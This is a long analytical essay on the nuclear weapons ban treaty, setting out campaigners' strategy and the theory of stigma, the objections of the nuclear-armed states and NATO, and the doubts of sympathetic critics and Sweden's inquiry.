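States could begin with a framework agreement on nuclear weapons and add separate agreements on use, possession, fissile material or the destruction of stockpiles. One precedent is a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which consists of a general agreement and separate protocols, most of them on particular weapons. The New Agenda Coalition put the NPT at the centre of such a framework, with the test-ban treaty and a future fissile material treaty around it.

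This would let governments join a process without accepting every obligation at once. Borrie and colleagues identified its ambiguity as a key feature. The ambiguity might attract more participants, but they would then have to negotiate the order of the steps, one of their main disagreements.

Article 36 objected that many of the steps proposed under the step-by-step approach dated from the 1950s and that events had overtaken some of them. For example, most nuclear-armed states had already stopped explosive testing. Supporters could point to the United States' statement at the 2014 Vienna conference that its stockpile had shrunk by 85 per cent since 1967. Ireland's foreign minister, Charles Flanagan, in effect replied at the 2015 NPT conference that no multilateral process had eliminated a single nuclear weapon. Both statements can be true, because the cuts came from unilateral decisions and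 from agreements between Washington and Moscow.

Campaigners chose a short ban mainly because the nuclear-armed states could block the other routes. Article 36 argued that treating these states as essential participants would let them decide whether talks began, what they covered, how fast they went and whether they succeeded. A short text also avoided detailed rules on dismantling weapons. The nuclear-armed states would have a particular interest in writing such rules and could use them as an excuse not to join.

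Article 36 had a regional precedent in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states adopted in 1967 without the nuclear-armed states in the negotiations. Argentina and Brazil, two important countries in the region, were sceptical during the talks, and the treaty did not take effect for either of them until 1994. By 2013 nuclear-weapon-free zones covered 115 countries. Tlatelolco shows that states can write a nuclear prohibition without the possessors, but a zone mainly governs weapons on its members' own territory, while a global ban was supposed to influence weapons that belonged to others.

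Campaigners also considered a treaty banning only the use of nuclear weapons. Article 36 rejected this option because it might make indefinite possession look legitimate and would give states without the weapons little to do. The group also doubted that such a treaty would be easier to achieve, since deterrence depends on a credible threat of use.

The British scholar Ritchie (2016) observed in a paper for the UN working group that the choice of route depends on what people think the next step is for and whether they think it is feasible. No treaty can replace the possessors' cooperation in dismantling warheads, but states without nuclear weapons may be able to start making them less valued on their own. Reaching Critical Will's *New publication on banning nuclear weapons* summarises a paper that compared the convention, the ban and the framework and found the ban the most effective and achievable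 option in the circumstances. The case that a ban was achievable was strong because a willing majority could finish one, but the case that it would be effective depended on the theory of stigma.

### How stigma was supposed to work

Stigma, in this debate, means social disapproval that damages the reputation of states that have or rely on a weapon. Article 36 drew on the work of the political scientists Nina Tannenwald, who studied why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, and Richard Price, who studied the taboo against chemical weapons. In this view, governments and citizens come to see certain weapons as incompatible with the kind of country they want theirs to be.

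Article 36 expected a treaty to extend the existing stigma against using nuclear weapons to making and possessing them. The treaty would also weaken a defence that governments with nuclear weapons often give, that no rule forbids them to keep the weapons. After a ban, they would have to say that there was a rule and that they had refused to join the treaty.

This requires enough members, from enough parts of the world, for outsiders to see the rule as a general standard rather than one group's opinion. It also requires governments to care about their reputation. Article 36 noted that all the parties to Syria's civil war denied using chemical weapons. Their denials suggest that the stigma was real, but it had not prevented the weapons from being used.

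Article 36 thought that a NATO member could join the ban without leaving the alliance, and the 56 former leaders and ministers later agreed. Article 36 reasoned that NATO's statement that it will remain a nuclear alliance is in a policy document, which is not legally binding, and that the five European countries then thought to host American bombs did so under separate agreements with Washington. If a member joined the ban, its allies would have to adjust their own policies to work with it.

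For this to happen, at least one important ally has to join, or enough of its citizens have to demand that it join. Otherwise the treaty's clause on assistance does not bind any of the governments whose assistance matters most. Campaigners cited New Zealand as a country that had withstood American displeasure. It banned nuclear weapons from its territory in 1987, and the United States suspended their military alliance. By 2014 the two countries had agreed to restore full military cooperation, with the ban still in place. This shows that New Zealand could tolerate the suspension, but it has no hostile nuclear power nearby. Poland and South Korea do, and would have to weigh the risk differently.

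The campaign group Article 36 expected a ban treaty to lead more investors to avoid companies that help to produce nuclear weapons. A 2013 survey by the Dutch peace group now called PAX found that 298 financial institutions had about $314 billion invested in 27 such companies. Many of the institutions were in countries without nuclear weapons, such as Germany, Japan and Norway, so those countries' laws could apply to them. Campaigners against cluster munitions had already persuaded some investors to withdraw from producers of those weapons. Disapproval can also affect investment without a treaty, as it did in 2004 when Norway's state pension fund adopted guidelines that excluded producers of key components for nuclear weapons.

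Divestment can work only if governments or banks treat investment as forbidden assistance, and if it costs the companies more than they earn from nuclear contracts. Article 36 acknowledged that taxpayers in the nuclear-armed states provided most of the money for the weapons, and those states could pay contractors more if private capital became expensive. The campaigners' better hope was that companies would worry about their other international business.

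Article 36 wanted campaigners to be able to ask politicians simply whether nuclear weapons should be legal or illegal. In Britain, it expected an international ban to give opponents of new nuclear-armed submarines an argument about legitimacy as well as cost. Such pressure depends on voters who care about the answer and can remove their government, so it would influence Britain more easily than China or North Korea.

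Allies, banks and publics are separate channels for putting pressure on a nuclear-armed state, so the theory does not fail if one of them does. In every case, though, that state's government has to conclude that keeping the weapons is worse for it than giving them up, even though its rivals may keep theirs. Article 36 did not expect this to happen quickly, and admitted that some states might ignore legal norms when they thought "vital national interests" were at stake. But it argued that treaties can gradually change what governments see as their interests. A state might first reject a rule openly, later follow it without saying so, and eventually accept it in all but name.

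As evidence, Article 36 cited Additional Protocol I of 1977, which expanded the law of war's protection of civilians. The United States resisted parts of it and never joined, but by 2014 the protocol had 173 parties, including China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. This is good evidence that a norm can spread despite American opposition. It is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons because, as Nystuen and Egeland noted, France and the United Kingdom attached reservations intended to keep those weapons outside the protocol.

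Reaching Critical Will also cited China and France, which joined the NPT long after it was written and became prominent supporters. But the NPT, unlike the ban treaty, let both keep their weapons.

### Did earlier bans come first?

The chair of the Nayarit conference said in 2014 that states had eliminated weapons after outlawing them. That order is roughly right, but the main precedents support different parts of the case for a ban.

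The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example of a treaty that led possessors to destroy large stockpiles, but possessors helped negotiate it, so it is a poor precedent for a ban made without them. A joint American and Soviet group discussed its main elements in the 1970s, and both powers took part in the Conference on Disarmament's negotiations on the text, which lasted until 1992.

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are closer to the ban-first approach. Willing governments left the forums that had failed to produce a ban and adopted their own treaties in 1997 and 2008, although major military powers stayed out. Article 36 pointed out in 2014 that the United States had not joined the landmine treaty but had not used, produced or transferred antipersonnel mines since 1997. The United States seemed to be following the rule without joining. But in 2024 it agreed to supply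 such mines to Ukraine, ending its restraint on transfers during a war it considered important.

Critics of these comparisons usually reply that the states possessing the other weapons had less at stake. An army that gives up landmines can defend its positions in other ways, and few governments thought their survival depended on cluster munitions. In 2010, by contrast, NATO described American nuclear weapons as "the supreme guarantee of the security of the Allies". Borrie and colleagues record the opponents' argument that nuclear weapons have helped to keep the peace in Europe and that a ban would increase the risk of major war.

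Supporters could answer that governments value nuclear weapons so highly partly because of prestige and belief, which a stigma is supposed to change. That is possible, but the task would still be harder than it was for landmines. The record on chemical weapons also suggests a long wait. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use, the option that Article 36 had rejected for nuclear weapons, and states did not adopt a treaty requiring their destruction until 1992.

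## The case of the nuclear-armed states and their allies against the treaty

The opponents of the ban set out their case in six main documents between October 2016 and December 2020. The United States circulated a paper within NATO ten days before the General Assembly's First Committee voted to open negotiations. On the day the conference adopted the treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France rejected it in a joint statement. Ford (2017) gave the fullest version of the case in *Responding to the “Ban”*, a speech on behalf of the Trump administration at a Washington think tank.

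NATO's governing council issued a statement against the treaty on 20 September 2017, the day it opened for signature, and another in December 2020. In October 2018 Russia and China joined the United States, the United Kingdom and France in opposing it in the *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, which the UK government published in full.

The opponents also argued that the ban harmed the NPT, which Ford expected to face a "competitor regime". Their other objections were about security, effectiveness, verification, fairness between open and closed societies, and alliances.

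### Security before disarmament

NATO's members think that threats have to shrink before governments feel safe enough to give up nuclear weapons. In its 2017 statement, NATO regretted that conditions for disarmament were "not favourable today" and complained that the treaty took no account of North Korea's nuclear programme. In 2016, Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, had listed what was missing: the participation of all relevant states, proven verification, and security conditions that favoured cooperation. *Progress Toward a Treaty to Prohibit Use or Possession of Nuclear Weapons*, Karp's briefing for students, reprints Toner's remarks.

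One argument against the treaty is that if NATO's three nuclear powers disarmed and Russia did not, Russia could threaten a nuclear attack without fearing one in return. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary-general, said in 2020 that giving up the alliance's deterrent without guarantees that others would do the same was "a dangerous option". Hill, a former NATO legal adviser, quotes this remark in *NATO and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2021), which sets out both sides of the dispute.

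The ban's supporters answer that security conditions will never be wholly favourable, and that disarmament can itself reduce tension. Some history supports them. In 1979, when relations with Moscow were bad and worsening, NATO decided to station new missiles in Europe and to offer talks about them at the same time. This eventually led to the 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles.

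The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that adversaries can disarm before they trust each other. But the United States and the Soviet Union both gave up missiles, after NATO had deployed its own, so the treaty supports the opponents' argument that disarmament must be reciprocal. It does not show that states without nuclear weapons can improve security by banning them.

The opponents have never said what favourable conditions would look like, which makes their argument hard to test. NATO says it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. *NATO Shores Up Hegemonial Power Through Nuke Deterrence* (Hall, 2016), an article by a German ICAN campaigner, calls this position a catch-22. If every nuclear power took the same position, none could ever disarm.

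In 2018 the five nuclear-weapon states called their gradual approach "proven" and cited deep cuts in stockpiles. Since then the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty has collapsed and the last limits on American and Russian strategic arsenals have expired. That is a poor record for the gradual approach, but it is also what one would expect if disarmament depends on security.

### Russia, China and India

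Russia defended its right to nuclear weapons more bluntly than the Western powers. Its delegate told the First Committee in 2016 that possession by the nuclear-weapon states was "absolutely legitimate" and predicted "fatal, destructive repercussions" from a ban, Hall reports. In early 2018 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the UN Security Council that Russia shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons but rejected the treaty's "unilateral methods", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Refuses to Join Deal Banning Nuclear Weapons*.

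Russia has long insisted that further nuclear cuts must take account of missile defences, conventional forces and weapons in space, three areas in which it fears American superiority. It would therefore want more than American nuclear cuts in return for disarming.

China abstained in 2016 instead of voting no. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it holds that the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, should reduce theirs before others do. It stayed away from the negotiations, arguing that disarmament should proceed gradually and through existing bodies. Hall took the abstentions by China, India and Pakistan as a sign that these countries could at least imagine a world without nuclear weapons. That became harder to believe of China in 2018, when it joined the other four in promising never to support, sign or ratify the treaty.

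India has never accepted the NPT, which the five want to protect, so its objection to the ban treaty is different. It regards the NPT's division of states into two classes as discriminatory. India says it would support a comprehensive convention, negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, that bound every state equally and included verification. By that standard, the ban treaty's provisions are inadequate and it was negotiated in the wrong forum. India's position is consistent, but it requires nothing of India for now, since any member of the Conference can block such negotiations.

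### Not a single weapon

Sanders-Zakre reports that the United States, the United Kingdom and France said in their statement of 7 July 2017 that the "purported ban" would not result in the elimination of a single nuclear weapon. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT repeated the point in 2018. NATO did so in 2020, according to DW's *NATO dismisses new anti-nuclear UN treaty as risky* (2020). Ford used the same point to argue that Article VI of the NPT, which obliges the United States to negotiate on "effective measures", does not oblige it to negotiate on ineffective ones.

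Supporters largely concede the prediction. William Perry, a former American defence secretary who welcomed the treaty, said that it would not have the power to eliminate existing weapons. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *U.S.: Nuke Ban Could Undermine NPT*, saw the treaty's value in further delegitimising the weapons. The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as an effective measure. Nine years later, the opponents' prediction about warheads has held. This doesn't refute the theory of stigma, because stigma was never supposed to work quickly, but supporters have to point to some other effect of the treaty.

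Ford also thought the treaty would make disarmament harder because, in his reading, Article 1 would forbid a nuclear-armed state that joined from helping another remove and dismantle its weapons. He overstated this, since the treaty prohibits assistance only with activities it bans, and dismantling a warhead is not one of them.

But he had noticed a real difficulty with sending warheads abroad for dismantling. In the 1990s Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their soil to Russia. Article 1 bans transfers of nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". Article 4 lifts that ban for a state that has to remove another country's weapons from its territory, but for a state with its own weapons it suspends only the ban on possession. A party that sent its own warheads abroad for dismantling might therefore break the treaty.

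### Verification

In August 2016, seven months before negotiations began, the American official Anita Friedt called a ban "polarizing and unverifiable," according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Weighs Nuclear Weapons Ban Talks* (2016). Hall replied at the time that the negotiators could easily settle the verification question by using the NPT's existing inspection arrangements, but they settled only part of it.

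Ford attacked the finished text on three points:

- **Disarmament.** The treaty left every significant question about verifying the destruction of weapons for later, so the idea that it provided a workable framework was "magical thinking".
- **Inspections in other states.** It required only the IAEA's basic safeguards agreement, although Iraq had shown more than 20 years earlier that a government could have such an agreement and hide a weapons programme.
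- **Former possessors.** This weak standard would be especially inadequate for states with long experience of building nuclear weapons.

He was right about disarmament, and the parties have still not chosen the authority that would verify it. Hill calls the mechanisms "clearly underdeveloped" and adds that if the parties choose a body other than the IAEA, the two might have competing roles in dismantling the same programme. He also points out that no other treaty has dealt with verifying the elimination of nuclear weapons. The ban therefore falls short of what disarmament would require, though there is no existing standard that it fails to meet.

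Ford's second point is weaker, because the NPT does not require the more intrusive Additional Protocol either. A fairer criticism is that the negotiators missed a chance to raise the minimum standard for safeguards. By endorsing the basic safeguards agreement again in 2017, they may also have made it harder to persuade countries such as Brazil to accept the protocol.

Ford's third point was mistaken, because Article 4 sets a higher standard for states that formerly possessed nuclear weapons. He also objected that the treaty set no deadline for destroying weapons, which was true until the parties chose a ten-year limit in 2022.

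### Pressure on open societies

Campaigners can lobby ministers, organise voters and shame banks in Britain or the Netherlands, but they can do very little of this in Russia or China and none of it in North Korea. In late 2020, ICAN listed partner organisations in 103 countries, with two in Russia, two in China and none in North Korea. Hill reports that NATO officials resented what they saw as a campaign aimed at Western democracies. Ford complained of a "pernicious false equivalency" between undemocratic states that wanted to overturn the global order and democracies that had used deterrence to preserve it.

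A campaign that succeeded only where governments answer to voters could disarm one side of a rivalry, or weaken its resolve, while the other side kept its weapons.

Hall answers that the treaty applies the same rule to everyone and challenges deterrence for all states, not only the United States. That is true of the text, but it does not answer the objection, which is about the uneven pressure behind the treaty. Russia's hostility is better evidence for the supporters. If Russia had seen the ban as a way to disarm the West, it would have had good reason to encourage it, or at least to keep quiet. Instead it voted against the negotiations and joined its rivals in condemning the treaty.

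The imbalance is still real, and it would be most serious for supporters if they began to succeed. No NATO government has yet given up nuclear weapons or nuclear protection because of the treaty, so the danger opponents describe has not arisen.

### The nuclear umbrella

In a paper dated 17 October 2016, the United States told its allies that a ban was "fundamentally at odds with NATO's basic policies on deterrence". It wanted them to vote no, "not to merely abstain", and to stay away from any negotiations, according to ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016). American officials had identified at least nine provisions in the UN working group's list of possible treaty provisions that would directly affect US commitments to allies in Europe and Asia.

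According to Hall's extracts, Washington expected a ban to interfere with port visits by US Navy ships. The Navy refuses to confirm or deny that a particular ship carries nuclear weapons, a policy it could not maintain in the ports of a country that had banned them. Flights by nuclear-capable bombers to reassure allies would face similar problems. An ally that signed the treaty might also decide that the law required it to block all of NATO's nuclear cooperation. Because NATO decides by consensus, one such ally could cause a great deal of disruption, and Washington feared an outcome that could "splinter Alliance consensus".

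JURIST's *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty* (2017) reports that the three Western powers credited nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. Defenders of the American nuclear umbrella also believe it discourages proliferation. Japan and South Korea could probably build nuclear weapons, and American protection gives them less reason to try. On this view, a ban that weakened the umbrella could lead to more nuclear-armed states.

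The Dutch peace group PAX replied that the working group's list was not a draft treaty. It argued in *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) that nothing proposed would stop states that joined a ban from taking part in military alliances or general defence operations. The outcome partly supported this argument, since the conference rejected an explicit ban on transit, one of the provisions most likely to affect visiting ships.

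Scholars who examined the final text mostly concluded that a NATO member could join the treaty and stay in the alliance, but could not remain under its nuclear umbrella. Hill cites a 2018 Norwegian study that found no legal obstacle to Norway joining, provided it distanced itself from alliance documents endorsing the possible use of nuclear weapons. NATO's founding treaty does not mention nuclear weapons and obliges each member to help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary".

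Hill accepts much of this analysis but thinks it misses the political obstacle. It is hard to imagine an ally that had joined the ban staying in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. The other members could also retaliate against it on unrelated matters it cared about. France has always stayed out of the group without leaving NATO, but it has its own nuclear weapons, and nobody suspects it of rejecting deterrence.

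The American officials had therefore understood the ban correctly. Hall accepts that it was meant to challenge deterrence and calls this one of the central reasons for supporting it. The long peace between the great powers cannot show whether the world would be safer without the nuclear umbrella, because deterrence is only one of several plausible explanations for that peace.

Ford raised a related problem about leaving the treaty. A party that was attacked during its 12 months' notice would stay bound until the war ended, and he thought this could amount to "national suicide" for a state facing overwhelming force. He read the clause correctly, but it makes little practical difference for most parties, because they could not build a bomb in the middle of a war. It would matter to a country that wanted another state's nuclear weapons to protect it.

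### Can the treaty bind states that reject it?

The nuclear-armed states' lawyers knew that the treaty could not bind states that did not join it. They were more worried about customary law, which requires both a general practice among states and a belief that the law demands it (*opinio juris*). The fact that most countries have no nuclear weapons is not enough to create a custom, because a country may go without them for lack of money or need, or because of its promise under the NPT.

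A treaty can contribute to customary international law if states outside it begin to follow its rule and accept it as legally binding. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for this in 1969, when it ruled on West Germany's disputes with Denmark and the Netherlands over the North Sea seabed. State practice had to be extensive and virtually uniform, and it had to include that of the states whose interests the rule specially affected.

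Hill sees a strong argument that a nuclear ban specially affects the states with nuclear weapons and their allies. If so, their refusal keeps a customary ban from forming, even for other states. Judge Shahabuddeen had offered an answer in his dissent from the World Court's 1996 opinion. He argued that because nuclear weapons could destroy all states, whether a state is specially affected should depend on the consequences of their use, not on who owns them. By that test, the ban specially affects Kiribati as much as France. But France would still be specially affected, so its refusal would still count.

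The persistent objector rule exempts a state from a custom it has openly opposed from the start, but the rule matters only once the custom has formed. The precedent usually cited is a 1951 fisheries case, in which the International Court of Justice held that a supposed ten-mile limit on the width of bays could not apply to Norway because Norway had always opposed it.

The opponents intend their statements to secure both protections. NATO's members declared in 2017 that they would accept no argument that the treaty "in any way contributes to the development of customary international law". The five nuclear-weapon states said much the same in 2018, and NATO repeated its declaration in 2020. India has also denied that the treaty contributes to custom. International law does not specify how often a state has to object, so repeating the objection is an easy precaution against a later claim that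 silence meant consent. Hill considers the strategy effective and expects NATO's members to renew their objection from time to time, perhaps at meetings of the treaty's parties.

Ford went further and argued that the treaty's text disproved any rule against possession, because a state may join while it still has nuclear weapons. This argument is unconvincing because the Chemical Weapons Convention also let states join with stockpiles and destroy them afterwards, and nobody concludes from this that chemical weapons are lawful.

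Some lawyers who favour disarmament do not rely on the treaty creating new customary law. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2021) argues that the treaty affirms an existing prohibition on the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states cannot answer this argument by objecting to the treaty, because they accept the general rules that protect civilians and dispute only how they apply. But the argument does not cover possession, and it has to overcome the exception that the World Court left open in 1996 for extreme self-defence. NATO's lawyers noticed that the treaty's preamble omits this exception and describes "any use" as contrary to the law of armed conflict.

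Persistent objection cannot exempt a state from a peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of genocide. But a rule becomes peremptory only when the international community of states as a whole accepts it, and a nuclear ban has nothing like that acceptance. Hill thinks the treaty is unlikely to produce even an ordinary customary ban. With all nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member outside the treaty, he is almost certainly right for now.

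### The letters to Sweden and to the treaty's parties

Opponents also applied pressure in private. Before the First Committee's vote in October 2016, diplomats told ICAN about several approaches opponents had made to their governments. Hall watched Afghanistan's delegate leave the room just before the vote and return for the next resolutions. At least seven states that voted on everything else that day did not vote on this resolution.

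Sweden, which was not then in NATO but cooperated closely with it, voted for the treaty in July 2017. The following month the American defence secretary, James Mattis, wrote to his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist. According to The Local's *US Defence Secretary Mattis warned Sweden not to sign anti-nuclear weapons treaty* (2017), the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet understood the letter to mean that signing the treaty would affect peacetime defence cooperation and the possibility of American military support in a crisis. Defense News' *Mattis reportedly threatens Swedish defense cooperation over nuclear treaty* (2017) cites a second Swedish paper's report that signing would also rule out joining NATO later. The Pentagon would not discuss the letter but confirmed that it strongly discouraged states from signing.

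Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official responsible for Europe, told Defense News that the threat lacked some credibility because Sweden was a close friend in a dangerous neighbourhood and downgrading the relationship would hurt the United States too. Swedish campaigners quoted in ICAN's *Swedish Foreign Minister wants to sign the ban* said the existing cooperation did not involve nuclear weapons. After further warnings from the American ambassador to NATO, Sweden's foreign minister, Margot Wallström, said "We do not care about threats", according to Daily Sabah's *Sweden defies US, NATO threats over UN nuclear ban treaty* (2018).

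In July 2019 Wallström announced that Sweden would not sign. According to AFP's *Sweden says not signing UN nuclear treaty* (2019), she cited the lack of a clear definition of the weapons covered and doubts about how the treaty related to others such as the NPT. The threats may have contributed, but Hultqvist had reportedly opposed signing from the start, and Sweden had raised its concerns about the text when voting for it. Sweden joined NATO in 2024 and is now an umbrella state.

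In October 2020, when the treaty had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed, the United States sent the second letter to states that had already ratified. It told them that they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). None withdrew, and the fiftieth ratification came within days of the letter becoming public.

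### Alarm or caution?

ICAN argued in 2016 that the American paper showed that opponents expected a ban to have an effect. The United States said that a ban without the nuclear-armed states would be meaningless, yet it warned its allies of serious military consequences. Beatrice Fihn, ICAN's director, saw "straightforward panic" in the 2020 letter.

A treaty could leave every Russian warhead in place and still disrupt NATO, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. One would also expect a cautious government to make this effort even if it thought the risk was small, because a letter takes little work to send and losing the use of an ally's ports or airfields would be a serious setback. The American paper mostly described what the treaty could do and what some allies might feel pressured to do. Governments that want to count as persistent objectors have to keep objecting whether or not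 they fear the treaty's effects.

The opponents do not seem to have been willing to sacrifice much to stop the treaty, which is a better measure of their alarm. Austria, Ireland, Kazakhstan and Malta joined it as members of NATO's Partnership for Peace, and all four are still in the partnership. The pressure was heaviest on NATO members and Sweden, where signing would have had direct military consequences. This suggests that the United States thought the ban could matter if a close partner joined. No NATO member has joined, so nobody yet knows whether that view was right.

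## Supporters of disarmament who doubted the treaty

Some people who wanted a world without nuclear weapons thought the ban was a poor way to reach it. George Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sympathised with the campaigners' frustration but thought the treaty might make disarmament less likely. In *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Perkovich (2017) wrote that the nuclear-armed states had made a ban nearly inevitable by failing to pursue disarmament in good faith. He thought that American and Russian talk of past cuts reminded much of the world of a slaveholder who now had only 32 slaves instead of a hundred.

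The sympathetic critics wanted a better treaty or wanted its supporters to work on something else, whereas NATO's governments did not want any ban while deterrence lasted.

### What would a disarmed state be allowed to keep?

Perkovich's main complaint about the May 2017 draft was that it did not define what states would have to eliminate. He asked whether a disarmed state could keep its ballistic missiles and who would monitor its weapons scientists and laboratories. He also asked what would happen to the fissile material from its warheads, given that nobody knows exactly how much such material exists.

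The answers would also affect countries that had never had nuclear weapons. A workable system might require much more intrusive inspection of civilian nuclear industry everywhere, or might put all production of nuclear fuel under the control of a few former nuclear-armed states. Perkovich asked whether the hundred or so countries that supported the ban would accept such a system and share its cost. A few weeks later, Brazil successfully resisted stricter inspections, which suggests that some would not.

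He also saw a problem with enforcement. Violations of nuclear agreements normally go to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states could veto action against themselves. They would be unlikely to accept any other enforcer.

Perkovich also thought it would make sense to find other defences before prohibiting nuclear weapons, because a state would most likely use them after a conventional or biological attack that it could not stop by other means. The treaty banning biological weapons, which campaigners often cite as a model, has no inspection system. The nuclear-armed states accepted it partly because they could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, a protection that nuclear disarmament would remove.

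In *The Real Problem With a Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2017), Matthew Harries of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, agreed that a world without nuclear weapons would be better in the long term. He and the British scholar Nick Ritchie then debated the ban's practical effects and how it could lead to disarmament in *The Real “Problem” With a Ban Treaty?* (2017). Ritchie pointed out that states had at first resisted the norms against the slave trade and colonialism but later accepted them. If the ban failed, he added, disarmament would be in much the same position as before.

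Harries replied that states would still want proof that their rivals were disarming too, and that the ban's supporters had put off this problem. The slave trade is an imperfect precedent for the same reason, since a country that gave it up lost money but did not become easier to attack. Ritchie's point that there was little to lose holds only if a failed ban would do no harm, which the critics disputed.

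Similar questions remain open. In 2026, Christopher Watterson, writing for the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, asked how anyone would detect hidden weapons after disarmament and who would stop a state that cheated, by force if necessary.

### The dispute over a safeguards standard

The treaty does not require every party to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol. John Carlson, formerly Australia's chief safeguards official, objected to this in NTI's collection of comments by five experts, *Global Perspectives on the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*. He argued that disarmament depends on rigorous and universal standards, but that the treaty set different standards for different parties, which he blamed on the four-week negotiation.

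A reluctant government could also cite the new treaty as a reason to refuse the protocol. Lars-Erik Lundin, a Swedish diplomat who reviewed the treaty for his government, made this case in the most detail in *Utredning av konsekvenserna av ett svenskt tillträde till konventionen* ("Inquiry into the consequences of a Swedish accession to the treaty") (2019). He noted that the NPT parties had agreed in 2010 that the protocol should apply everywhere in a world without nuclear weapons, and reasoned that as many states as possible should therefore adopt it before then.

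Lundin also cited a 2018 statement in which Brazil called the ban "the new standard for nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation". The statement gives Lundin's argument some support, but Brazil went on to mention nuclear safety and security, not safeguards. Brazil had also refused the protocol long before 2017, so its continued refusal does not show that the ban has done harm.

For states that already have the protocol, moreover, the ban is stricter than the NPT, because it adds a separate duty to keep it.

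Before the talks began, the American analysts Mount and Nephew (2017) warned in *A nuclear weapons ban should first do no harm to the NPT* about "forum-shopping", in which a government that wanted to escape inspections might leave the NPT and claim that belonging to the ban treaty proved its good intentions. They worried most about North Korea and Iran.

Mount and Nephew proposed that only NPT members in good standing should be able to join the ban, and that a state should automatically lose its standing in the ban if the IAEA found that it had broken its NPT obligations. This would have closed the loophole, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, four of the nine nuclear-armed states, would have had to give up their weapons before joining, rather than joining first and disarming under supervision. Mount and Nephew also offered a weaker version, which would have required only existing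 NPT members to stay in the NPT.

The conference adopted neither version. But the ban would still require a state that left the NPT to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards, so the state would gain less than Mount and Nephew feared, though it could use the ban as political cover. Neither North Korea nor Iran has joined the ban.

### Lost effort and a shrinking middle

Several critics thought diplomats should concentrate on preventing nuclear war. In the NTI collection, Irma Arguello, who leads a Latin American network on nuclear policy, prioritized reducing the risk of nuclear use and complained that the treaty's regular meetings would add to diplomats' workload. Lewis Dunn, a former American ambassador, wanted states to stop relying on nuclear weapons as tools of power by 2045. He thought this had to happen before states could physically eliminate the weapons.

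Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, adopted Dunn's goal in an article written two days after the vote. He urged the ban's supporters to concentrate on preserving the existing norms against using nuclear weapons in war and against testing them. Otherwise the treaty might repeat the failure of the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war eleven years before the Second World War. But the Nuremberg tribunal later relied on that pact to convict German leaders of waging aggressive war, so a prohibition that fails at first can still become useful.

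Most of the ban's supporters had no part in talks between the United States and Russia or between India and Pakistan, so their diplomats could not have negotiated lower alert levels even if they had skipped the ban negotiations in New York. This weakens the argument that the ban diverted effort from other disarmament work. The argument is stronger for nuclear testing, because any government can press others to ratify the 1996 test-ban treaty, but the ban's parties have done that too.

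The critics also expected the middle ground among states to shrink. The American scholar William Potter had attended NPT meetings for 27 years and the first round of the ban talks. In *Disarmament Diplomacy and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Potter 2017), he compared the politics to the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events. Nuclear-armed states, American allies, other states without the weapons and campaigners all saw the ban differently. A treaty makes it harder to stay between these positions, because each government has to decide whether to join. Before 2017, Japan could sign a statement about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and still rely on the American arsenal.

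In the NTI collection, Andrea Berger, a non-proliferation specialist, predicted more polarisation and held both sides responsible. Perkovich feared a backlash if governments that had to defend deterrence in public found that most voters agreed with them. He noted that more than 60 per cent of states favoured a ban, but that more than 60 per cent of the world's people lived in states that did not.

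Replying to two other American critics, Ritchie (2017) called the treaty a symptom of division rather than its cause. Krepon had also written in *Disarmament Diplomacy and the Ban Treaty* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017) that fears for the NPT "may be overdrawn" and that stalled arms reductions endangered it more.

### Sweden

Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017. In its explanation of the vote, which Lundin reprints, it said that besides the Additional Protocol it had wanted a clearer statement of the NPT's importance, no clause on testing, and a ban on direct assistance only. Other delegations had rejected most of the about 20 amendments it proposed.

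Sweden's foreign minister, Margot Wallström, announced that she hoped to sign the treaty, ICAN reports, but she first commissioned Lundin's inquiry. Lundin spoke to more than 100 people and concluded in January 2019 that Sweden should "neither accede to nor sign the Treaty in its present form".

One reason was the unclear scope of the ban on assistance. Many materials, components and research methods have both civilian and nuclear-weapon uses. Lundin thought uncertainty about what was banned could discourage foreign companies from making long-term agreements and delay decisions on military exercises. ICAN told parliament that his report contained misunderstandings and misrepresentations. The treaty's wording on assistance closely follows that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Sweden already applied. But Sweden's military partners did not openly rely on chemical weapons for their defence,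 so similar wording would have caused more difficulties in a nuclear treaty.

Lundin's other main reason was security. Sweden was exposed, near Russia, and was planning jointly with Finland for war. Joining the ban would look like a fundamental criticism of its neighbours' defence doctrine. It would also rule out membership of NATO, which Sweden later joined, for as long as NATO remained a nuclear alliance.

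He also rejected joining the treaty to improve it from inside. Article 12 obliges parties to encourage others to join, so Sweden would have had to promote a text it was trying to change. It also could not sign as a gesture, because Swedish governments sign treaties only when they clearly intend to ratify them.

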